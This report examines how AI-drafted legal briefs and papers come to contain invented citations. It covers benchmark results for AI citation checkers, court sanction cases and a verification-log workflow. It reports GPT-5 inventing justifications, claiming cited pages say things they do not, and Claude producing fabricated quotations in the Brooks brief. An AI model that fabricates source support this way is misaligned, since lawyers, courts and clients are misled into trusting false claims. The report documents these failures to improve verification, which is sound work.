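Liu and colleagues, who also measured how often ChatGPT invents cases, built LePhantomCite, a test for checkers with 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. The researchers put errors into half of these: invented citations, mismatched names, wrong pinpoints, misquotations and misdescribed rulings. The other 300 are a language model's statements of what real cases decided, which the researchers checked against Westlaw.

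The researchers ran the checkers on 390 of the excerpts. Their own agent could search CourtListener and the web and read the opinions it found. After each step, it updated a list of the citations, quotations and claims in the excerpt and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It had to finish within 30 steps. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with similar search tools and a limit of 30 turns.

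| Checker | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B agent | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

The GPT-5 agent missed about one error in six, but most of its flags were wrong. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors, but three-quarters of its flags were right. The two use different models and different programs around them, so the test can't show which explains the difference in results.

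About 25% of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error, so its precision figures would not hold for an ordinary brief. If the test excerpts had the same mix and each false alarm concerned a different citation, Claude Code wrongly flagged about 6% of correct citations and the GPT-5 agent about 40%. At those rates, in a brief where 2% of citations were wrong, precision would be roughly 17% for Claude Code and 4% for the GPT-5 agent.

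The GPT-5 agent caught 95.2% of misquotations, 83.2% of misdescribed rulings and 52.8% of wrong pinpoint citations. Pinpoint citations were hard to check partly because many free copies of opinions lack the printed page numbers.

#### Steps wasted and citations not found

The researchers examined why the GPT-5 agent missed invented citations, mismatched names and misquotations. In 36.7% of the misses, the agent reached the 30-step limit before it had checked the citation. It often wasted steps, repeating a citation lookup in 39.7% of runs. Another 30.6% of the misses were lapses such as stopping early or giving the answer in the wrong format.

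The program running the agent could prevent some of this by storing every lookup, returning the saved result when the agent repeats one, and keeping the run going while any citation is still pending. If the run hits its limit first, the program should report the remaining citations as unchecked, since a reader would otherwise take the lack of a flag as approval.

Claude Code repeated calls less often, and only 7.4% of its calls were exact duplicates. But 21.5% of its calls to CourtListener were invalid because it guessed the names of the search tools instead of looking them up.

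The test also included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, confirmed 40 through other searches and left 33 undecided. These agents made the same mistake as those in HALLMARK, but GPT-5, the stronger model, made it less often. A lawyer who cites obscure or unpublished decisions should expect more false alarms than one who cites famous cases.

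### The right case at the wrong page

Verma tested the models' judgment without requiring them to find the source. He gave each model a passage with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the source supported the claim. If the citation didn't point to a specific page, the model received the whole opinion. About 2,000 citations came from court opinions and 750 from briefs. He then replaced some citations with an unrelated case, some with another case from the same document, and some with a different page of the right case.

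The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 74% to 93% of the cases from the same document, which Verma could test only in court opinions. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma suggests that briefs may make narrower claims, so that a wrong page stands out more, but he did not test this.

Models often treated a page on the right topic as support. One quotation concerned the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which courts judge a company's statements in context. The correct source was page 364 of a case about Donald Trump's casino bonds, but Verma changed the cited page to 371, which describes competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context, but the wording it gave does not appear there.

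GPT-5 gave invented reasons like this for roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. A lawyer who reads only the model's explanation would find it convincing. In 92% of the missed errors that involved a quotation, the quoted words were not on the page, so a plain text search would have caught those errors.

Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for quoted words, judge the specific page, and not claim that a source states something unless the words are there. The table shows the results for court opinions.

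| Model | Wrong pages caught | Correct citations flagged | Caught, stricter prompt | Flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |

Every model caught more errors with the stricter prompt but also flagged more correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false positive rate tripled. The true detection rates may be somewhat higher than these figures, because a neighboring page sometimes supports the claim too. Legal analysts who judged a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

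### Which checker for which check

Programs are best at comparing exact values, and models are more useful where the wording can vary. The table divides the work accordingly.

| Check | Start with | If that doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case or paper exist? | A lookup by number, then by title or name | An agent searches other sources, and a person decides |
| Is it the one named? | A program that compares every field | A person looks at abbreviations and likely typing errors |
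| Is the quotation exact? | A text search of the source | A person looks for altered wording |
| Is the pinpoint right? | A page-range check and a text search of the cited page | A person reads the page |
| Does the source support the claim? | A model that has the cited text | A person reads the passage |
| Is it still in force? | A citator, a retraction database or the list of amendments | A person reads the later document |
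| Is the account detail right? | A program that reads the live record | A person resolves the conflict |

For the support check, the model should copy the sentence it relies on, and a program should confirm that the sentence is on the page. This method would expose invented reasons like those GPT-5 gave, though Verma did not test it. It would not catch a genuine sentence that fails to support the claim, so a person still has to read any passage that matters.

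In a contract, a program can likewise confirm that "60 days" appears in Amendment 2, and a model can help find clauses that might limit that period, but neither result proves that no exception exists. None of the studies in this section tested contracts or customer records, so their error rates are only a rough guide for either.

The right balance between false positives and misses depends on the purpose of the check as well as its type. A conference with few reviewers and thousands of submissions needs a low false positive rate. A lawyer checking an AI draft before filing should accept more false positives to get fewer misses, because clearing a flag takes minutes and citing an invented case can bring a sanction.

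### Testing a checker before relying on it

A good score on one set of references may not carry over to another. In *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first test set but 1,379 of the 2,889 (48%) in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, wrongly flagging 94% of real references in the first set and 26% in the second. The false references in the first set were made by deliberate edits, while the second set came from actual papers, with the untidy formatting and missing details common in such papers.

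Shi and colleagues describe the results on the two sets as consistent. Their statistical comparison covers only the share of false references that GPTZero's checker caught, which was 72.4% in both sets. The checker's false positive rate rose from 17% to 47%. In separate trials, they found that general-purpose models did not reliably search the web when told to, which may account for some of the instability.

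Their own system did best on both sets. It extracts the details of each reference, compares them with references it has already confirmed, searches the web, and consults scholarly sources if doubt remains. It caught 97.1% and 95.1% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.8% and 5.2% of real ones. The researchers who built the system also built the test, so an independent trial would be more convincing. The system also immediately accepts any reference that is similar enough to a confirmed one, which looks risky because a title with one altered word might pass.

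A company or law firm should test a checker on its own material. The test set needs both false items and correct ones, including correct items that are likely to cause false alarms because they are new, obscure or oddly formatted. False items are easy to create by changing one detail at a time, but the set should also include real errors from past drafts. Kim and colleagues found several wrong details in 79% of false references from real incidents, compared with 13% of those they had made by altering genuine references.

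A person has to confirm the labels before anyone uses them to score a checker, because when the checker and a label disagree, either could be wrong. An audit of HALLMARK's main set found that 27 references labeled as false were real papers.

The results should show each type of error separately, because a total can hide the fact that a checker never detects wrong authors. Undecided items also need their own count. The false positive rate of bibtex-updater is 5.1% if its undecided references count as correct and 14.0% if they count as flags, and someone has to review those references either way.

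Small tests give imprecise estimates. If a checker catches 27 of 30 false items of one type, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 98%. If it wrongly flags 10 of 200 correct items, its false positive rate could be between about 2% and 9%. If 2% of items are false and the checker catches 90% of them, its precision would be 43% at the lower false positive rate and 17% at the higher one. Most of the test set should therefore be correct items, to narrow the estimate of that rate.

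None of these four studies tested Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The newest models they tested were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. Newer models may do better, but neither a higher version number nor a larger size guarantees it. In Verma's tests, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught fewer than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

A model can change even when its name stays the same. Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026 and again in September with the same prompt, and its false positive rate on the main set rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. Rewording the prompt changed the false positive rates of the models they tested by 10 to 37 percentage points. A company should keep its test set and rerun it whenever the vendor updates the model or anyone edits the prompt, and every few months even if nothing appears to have changed.

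## What the person who approves the output must do

After the automated checks, a person usually decides whether the brief, letter or payment goes out. That person is often the last one who could stop a false item, but many approvers read only the draft before approving it.

### Why reading a draft is a weak check

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, 2024) tested how well people judge AI answers from their wording. The 301 participants, all in the United States, read questions with a model's explanation of its answer. They estimated how likely the answer was to be correct, without seeing the model's internal probability.

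Study participants overestimated how often answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. All three models are now outdated.

Of the 301 participants, 179 read explanations that the researchers had varied in length and in how certain they sounded. When explanations sounded less certain for answers to which the model assigned a lower internal probability, participants judged the model's accuracy more correctly and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A developer can adjust the wording this way, but someone who approves drafts from a commercial chatbot usually cannot.

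Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of model confidence, which gave hard questions more weight than usual. The models got only 50% to 63% of the chosen questions right. People used to a more accurate chatbot would overestimate these models' accuracy, so the study may exaggerate how overconfident people are in everyday use. This objection applies less to the effect of explanation length, which comes from comparing short explanations with long ones.

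Unlike the study's participants, a reviewer can normally consult the sources. To avoid being swayed by a long explanation, the reviewer can write down what the source says before reading the model's account. The study did not test this method.

People also miss errors when checking is their whole task. *Anatomy Of A Citation Hallucination* (Riley, 2026) describes a brief in a lawsuit against Amazon over supplement labels. The lawyers used an AI tool to "harmonize" drafts, and it introduced a false citation. A fifth-year associate at the law firm Boies Schiller had the job of checking the citations and missed the false one. Even an edit that should affect only style can change a citation, so someone has to check the final text.

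### Invented references that pass review

Scientific papers go through several layers of review, and their references are easy to look up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers to measure how much the review catches. The papers came from PubMed Central, which collects journal articles, and from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN.

The researchers searched two large databases for each title and matched 95.1% of the references. They then removed entries that were not academic works, repaired badly copied titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar.

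An unmatched reference may still be real, for example if it has a typo or comes from an obscure journal. The researchers therefore used the years before 2023 as a baseline and counted only the later increase in unmatched references as hallucinated. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimated hallucination rate would be 0.4%.

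By August 2025, the estimated rate of hallucinated references was 0.21% in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. If those trends continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

This method estimates the total number of false references but cannot show which ones are false. It also assumes that the ordinary mismatch rate would have stayed the same without AI. If authors began citing more works that the databases lack, the method would count some of those as hallucinated. The rates are higher in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports the AI explanation but does not prove it.

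Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The researchers checked only whether a title exists, so a real paper that doesn't support the claim counted as correct. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so an invented work could pass once enough authors had copied the citation.

ArXiv's moderators screen manuscripts before posting them but do not systematically check reference lists. The manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of the non-existent references still passed moderation.

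Journal review caught few of the rest. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. The true figure would be lower if some were real works missing from the databases, since authors had no reason to remove those. The most influential tenth of journals had lower rates and the least influential tenth had higher ones, with no steady trend in between.

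The false references were hard to notice because most affected papers had only a few. The share of arXiv papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Familiar names can also mislead a reviewer. When a hallucinated reference named a real author, that author had on average 68.8% more publications than authors named in comparable real references.

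Papers with many authors had lower hallucination rates than those with one or a few. More readers may help, but large teams may also use AI differently.

### Three cases and the steps the lawyers missed

#### Nobody opened the cases

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, a lawyer who practices alone, filed a brief in a trademark dispute in the federal court in Manhattan. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026) that Feldman said he had found cases through Google, then put the brief through three rounds of AI review, using the research service vLex, a citation checker called Paxton AI and finally "AI to check again". He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

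Failla believed little of this account and concluded that AI had invented the citations. She added that even if it were all true, Feldman would have broken the rules by submitting cases he had not read. He blamed the cost of Westlaw, but he could have used Westlaw or Lexis at a bar association library, which he said he hadn't had time to visit.

Two days after Feldman filed the brief, Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of the false citations. Feldman asked MacMull to check the corrected version. When Failla demanded an explanation, Feldman's response attributed words to *Mata v. Avianca* that came from an article about the case. He then submitted a reply brief that cited another non-existent case, although the real case he meant was in one of his earlier letters.

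In February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment, so Feldman's client lost without a decision on the merits of its defense. According to The National Law Review (2026), she later ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for MacMull's work in uncovering and reporting the errors. That sum reflects a 10% cut in the fees, mostly because of Feldman's limited means.

#### The drafter and the signer relied on colleagues

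*Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2025) concerns an attempt to overturn a $24 million verdict for two children with lead poisoning. Danielle Malaty, a partner at the law firm Goldberg Segalla, used ChatGPT to research part of a motion. Her draft cited *Mack v. Anderson*, a case that does not exist. She did not read the cases she cited and expected other partners to review her work.

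Larry Mason, the lead partner, signed the motion after checking it for "typos, accuracy of fact". He trusted a colleague who specialized in appeals to get the law right, and he relied on a firm policy that he said banned AI. But the firm had changed that policy five days before he filed, to let lawyers use AI if they carefully reviewed the output.

Mason argued that nobody could expect him to check more than 50 citations. But *Mack* was new to the case and favored his client on the main dispute over evidence at trial. Judge Thomas Cushing found that a reasonable inquiry would at least have included reading *Mack*. Malaty knew the general risk, since she had written about the dangers of using AI output without verifying it.

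The other side reported on May 20, 2025, that it could not find *Mack*. At a hearing 58 days later, Mason said three times that the problem was a single case. His opponents then found 14 places in the motion where a cited case did not support the claim, along with errors in two earlier filings. Cushing ordered Mason to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, and struck two sections of the motion. He did not fine Malaty, because the Illinois rule covers the person who signs and because she had already lost her job.

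#### Nobody checked the corrections

*Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the judge's order in the Louisiana case *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers*. The plaintiff's lawyer, Wilkins, had Claude write a brief, and a law clerk found that some quotations in the first draft were invented. Wilkins told Claude about the errors, asked for corrections and filed the new version without reviewing it.

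The judge later found seven quotations that were missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Wilkins was fined $1,000 and had to take a three-hour course. He has promised that "a human with a law degree" will make a final check of every citation and quotation. This would catch such errors if the person checks the exact text that goes to the court.

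### Duties of the person who signs

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes the signer responsible for a filing. By presenting it, the signer certifies that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the filing's legal claims. The signer must first make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, to confirm that those authorities exist and are valid. Relying on an AI tool's report that a citation is correct does not meet this standard.

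A lawyer can let someone else draft a brief but remains responsible for what it contains. In 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi sanctioned lawyers on both sides of a case over AI-assisted briefs that cited non-existent decisions. She ordered four lawyers to pay a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from the district for two years. She also warned local lawyers against acting as a "rubberstamp" for filings.

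Judges in Failla's court must find bad faith before they impose sanctions on their own initiative, and deliberately avoiding the truth can count as bad faith. Failla found that Feldman was at least aware of a high probability that his method would produce false citations. A lawyer who suspects a problem therefore cannot escape sanctions by choosing not to check.

The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organization, gave similar advice in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Before submitting AI output to a court, lawyers must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors. They must also look for misleading arguments and omitted binding authority, which a check of the listed citations would not reveal. The opinion is guidance, not law, but an Illinois appeals court has cited it with approval.

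The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) adds an explicit rule that anyone who signs a court filing represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Insurance Journal's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) gives the starting date as June 15 and reports that courts can also sanction people who represent themselves. Walter's *Rules Round-Up* lists a reprimand, contempt and striking the document among the possible sanctions.

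Several Florida courts already had their own rules requiring people to disclose their use of AI, and the state's highest court wanted one standard. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, decided against a special AI rule because it considered existing rules sufficient. The difference matters little in practice to the signer, who needs to check the cases either way.

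Courts outside the United States also respond to false citations. Charlotin's database lists *Gonen v. Ashkenazi*, in which the Tel Aviv Magistrate Court dismissed a claim in January 2026 after a lawyer cited an invented case. The entry does not show how much the false citation contributed to the dismissal. In May 2026, a tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, warned a person without a lawyer for citing two invented cases.

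Rule 11 does not apply to a manager who sends a contract notice or a support worker who approves a refund. The company may still be liable, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's wrong advice, so it should decide in advance who checks the output and who approves it.

### Would heavier sanctions help?

Cushing wrote that earlier sanctions had "not stemmed the tide" of false citations. One possible reason is that skipping the checks can save money. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour and each citation takes five minutes to check, checking a brief with 20 citations costs $500. At the median recorded penalty of $3,000, a lawyer who cared only about money would skip the checks if the chance of having to pay was below one in six. With a $30,000 penalty, the chance would have to be below one in 60.

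Catching more false citations has the same effect in this calculation as raising the penalty. If courts ran every filing through a free citation lookup, they would be more likely to catch a lawyer who cites a false case, and the fines could stay the same. Someone would then have to review the results, because the lookup fails to find many real cases.

The calculation leaves out damage to careers, which can far exceed a fine. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina found that the conduct of Rudy Renfer, a former federal prosecutor, would ordinarily justify serious sanctions, but it limited its sanction to a public reprimand because of the professional consequences he had already suffered.

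Heavy sanctions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Feldman's client lost its case because of his conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client could sue him for malpractice, but that would require another lawsuit, and Feldman would have to be able to pay.

Large fines would often fall on small practices. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 39.5% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. She did not compare these figures with small firms' share of all filings, so they don't show that small firms make more mistakes per filing.

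People without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases, have no law license to lose and may be unable to pay a fine. They often have no subscription to Westlaw or Lexis, so if the free databases lack a real case that would have helped them, they may have to leave it out, while a better-funded opponent can cite it.

The cost of a database is a good reason to leave a case out, but not to cite it unread. "If Mr. Feldman could not verify a citation, he should not have cited it," Failla wrote. A person without a lawyer can follow the same rule, though it's harder for them. Courts could make it easier by providing free access to the decisions their rules allow people to cite.

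The fairest penalty depends mainly on what the person did after learning of the error. Someone who quickly corrects a first mistake could pay the other side's costs, within their means, and take a course. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) describes a similar order in Maine that required a lawyer to take a course and create "clear procedures" at her firm. Suspensions and large fines would be for people who repeat the conduct or mislead the court about it. Even then, a judge should avoid punishing the client if penalizing the lawyer would be enough.

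Case counts cannot show whether fines work, because the counts rise both when people file more false citations and when courts and opponents find more of them.

### The verification log

A log shows which claims someone has checked and which are still open. It needs one row for each claim, with the source, the exact location, the verdict, the checker and the time. Here is part of a log for a letter ending the maintenance contract that renews on March 1, 2027. The AI's draft gave the notice period as 30 days.

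| Claim | Source | Location | Verdict | Checker | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 30 days | Signed Amendment 2 | Paragraph 1 | Contradicted (60 days) | Mei Tan | Nov 16, 10:05 |
| The notice period is 60 days | Signed Amendment 2 | Paragraph 1 | Confirmed | Mei Tan | Nov 16, 10:06 |
| Notice must go by courier to the registered office | Signed agreement | Clause 18 | Confirmed | Mei Tan | Nov 16, 10:15 |
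| The registered office is 14 Mill Lane | Official company register | Supplier's entry | Undecided (website down) | Mei Tan | Nov 16, 10:20 |
| No later amendment changes clause 12.2 | Contract folder, email and signature system | All files since June 2026 | Undecided (email not searched) | Mei Tan | Nov 16, 10:40 |

The contradicted claim stays in the log so nobody puts it back into the letter. The open rows should appear at the top of the approver's page, because a message such as "95% checked" does not show whether the remaining 5% includes the delivery address.

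#### One person approves

The company should name one approver before the work starts, for example Jon Weiss, the head of purchasing. Tan can do the checks, but Weiss is responsible for the letter going out. If three managers share the approval, each may assume that another has looked at the sources.

Weiss should open the sources for the claims that would do the most damage if false, which here are the notice period, the address and the absence of later amendments. He does not need to repeat every check. In a brief, the approver would start with any unfamiliar case that conveniently settles the main dispute, as *Mack* seemed to do. A lawyer who signs a court filing also has a stricter duty to read the authorities it cites.

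Weiss approves the letter only when every claim it depends on is confirmed. If the register stays offline, he can ask the supplier to confirm its address in writing. He can delete any claim that is not essential.

A tight deadline does not change this rule. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026) reports that a lawyer blamed "tight time constraints" for his use of Claude to draft a motion that contained false quotations. Checking 40 citations at five minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, so the reviewer should reserve that time before the deadline. If there is less time, the brief should have fewer citations.

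#### Approve one exact version

The log should state which version of the document it covers. Before release, a program can compare the final text with the checked version and list every difference. If a claim has changed, its verdict goes back to "undecided". Under this rule, Claude's corrected quotations in *Brooks* would have needed a new check before Wilkins could file them.

The time column can reveal checks that nobody really did. If a log has 40 court opinions confirmed within five minutes, nobody read them. The times also show when a result may be out of date. An account balance confirmed at 9:00 may be wrong by 9:05, though a contract clause is probably still good the day after it was confirmed.

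A checker can still write "confirmed" without opening the source. Asking the checker to quote the sentence that supports each claim makes this harder, because a program or the approver can search the source for the quote. A company can also give reviewers a practice document with 20 claims, five of them false, and count how many of the false ones they catch. It should keep practice documents apart from real work so that nobody sends a planted error to a customer.

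The program that runs an AI agent can write the log automatically from each lookup and tool call. A person who approves a refund should see the live record next to the pending payment, with any differences marked.

### Correcting an error after release

The approver remains responsible after the document goes out. Professional rules in New York and Illinois require lawyers to correct a false statement they made to a court once they know it was false. In *Jordan*, Cushing considered the lawyers' most serious misconduct to be what they did after they had time to find and disclose the full extent of the errors.

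When someone reports a possible error, the approver should take these steps:

1. **Check the report against the source.** The AI tool that wrote the item cannot settle whether it is false.
2. **Stop anyone from relying on it.** This may mean withdrawing a brief, contacting the recipient of a letter or asking the bank to halt a payment.
3. **Tell the people affected.** They include the court or other recipient, and also the client or customer.
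4. **Recheck the whole document.** Then check other work from the same tool and the same drafter.
5. **Send a correction that lists each false item.** Every replacement needs its own row in the log.

The first notice shouldn't wait for the full recheck. Suppose the approver of a brief with 58 citations learns in the morning that one is invented. By that afternoon, the notice could name the false case and state that the firm has rechecked 12 citations, will finish the other 46 by Friday, and will report any further errors. Mason instead assured the judge that only one case was bad, which no one had yet established.

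The approver has to recheck other documents as well as the one in which the error appeared. Malaty had also used ChatGPT on two earlier motions in the same case. Goldberg Segalla asked to correct all three on August 20, three months after its opponents first reported that *Mack* did not exist. By then, the opponents' lawyer had started uncovering the errors. Cushing later accepted 59.5 hours at $1,000 an hour for that work.

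With a contract, the correction may have its own deadline. If the company sent its notice to an old address, it should send a new one to the registered office in time to arrive by December 30, even if it plans to argue that the first notice was valid. A new notice that arrives in January would not stop the contract from renewing.

If a company refunds the wrong customer, it has to recover the money, pay the right customer, fix both account records and tell anyone whose personal details it exposed. The wrong data may also have spread to invoices, emails or another database, so staff should find and correct each copy.
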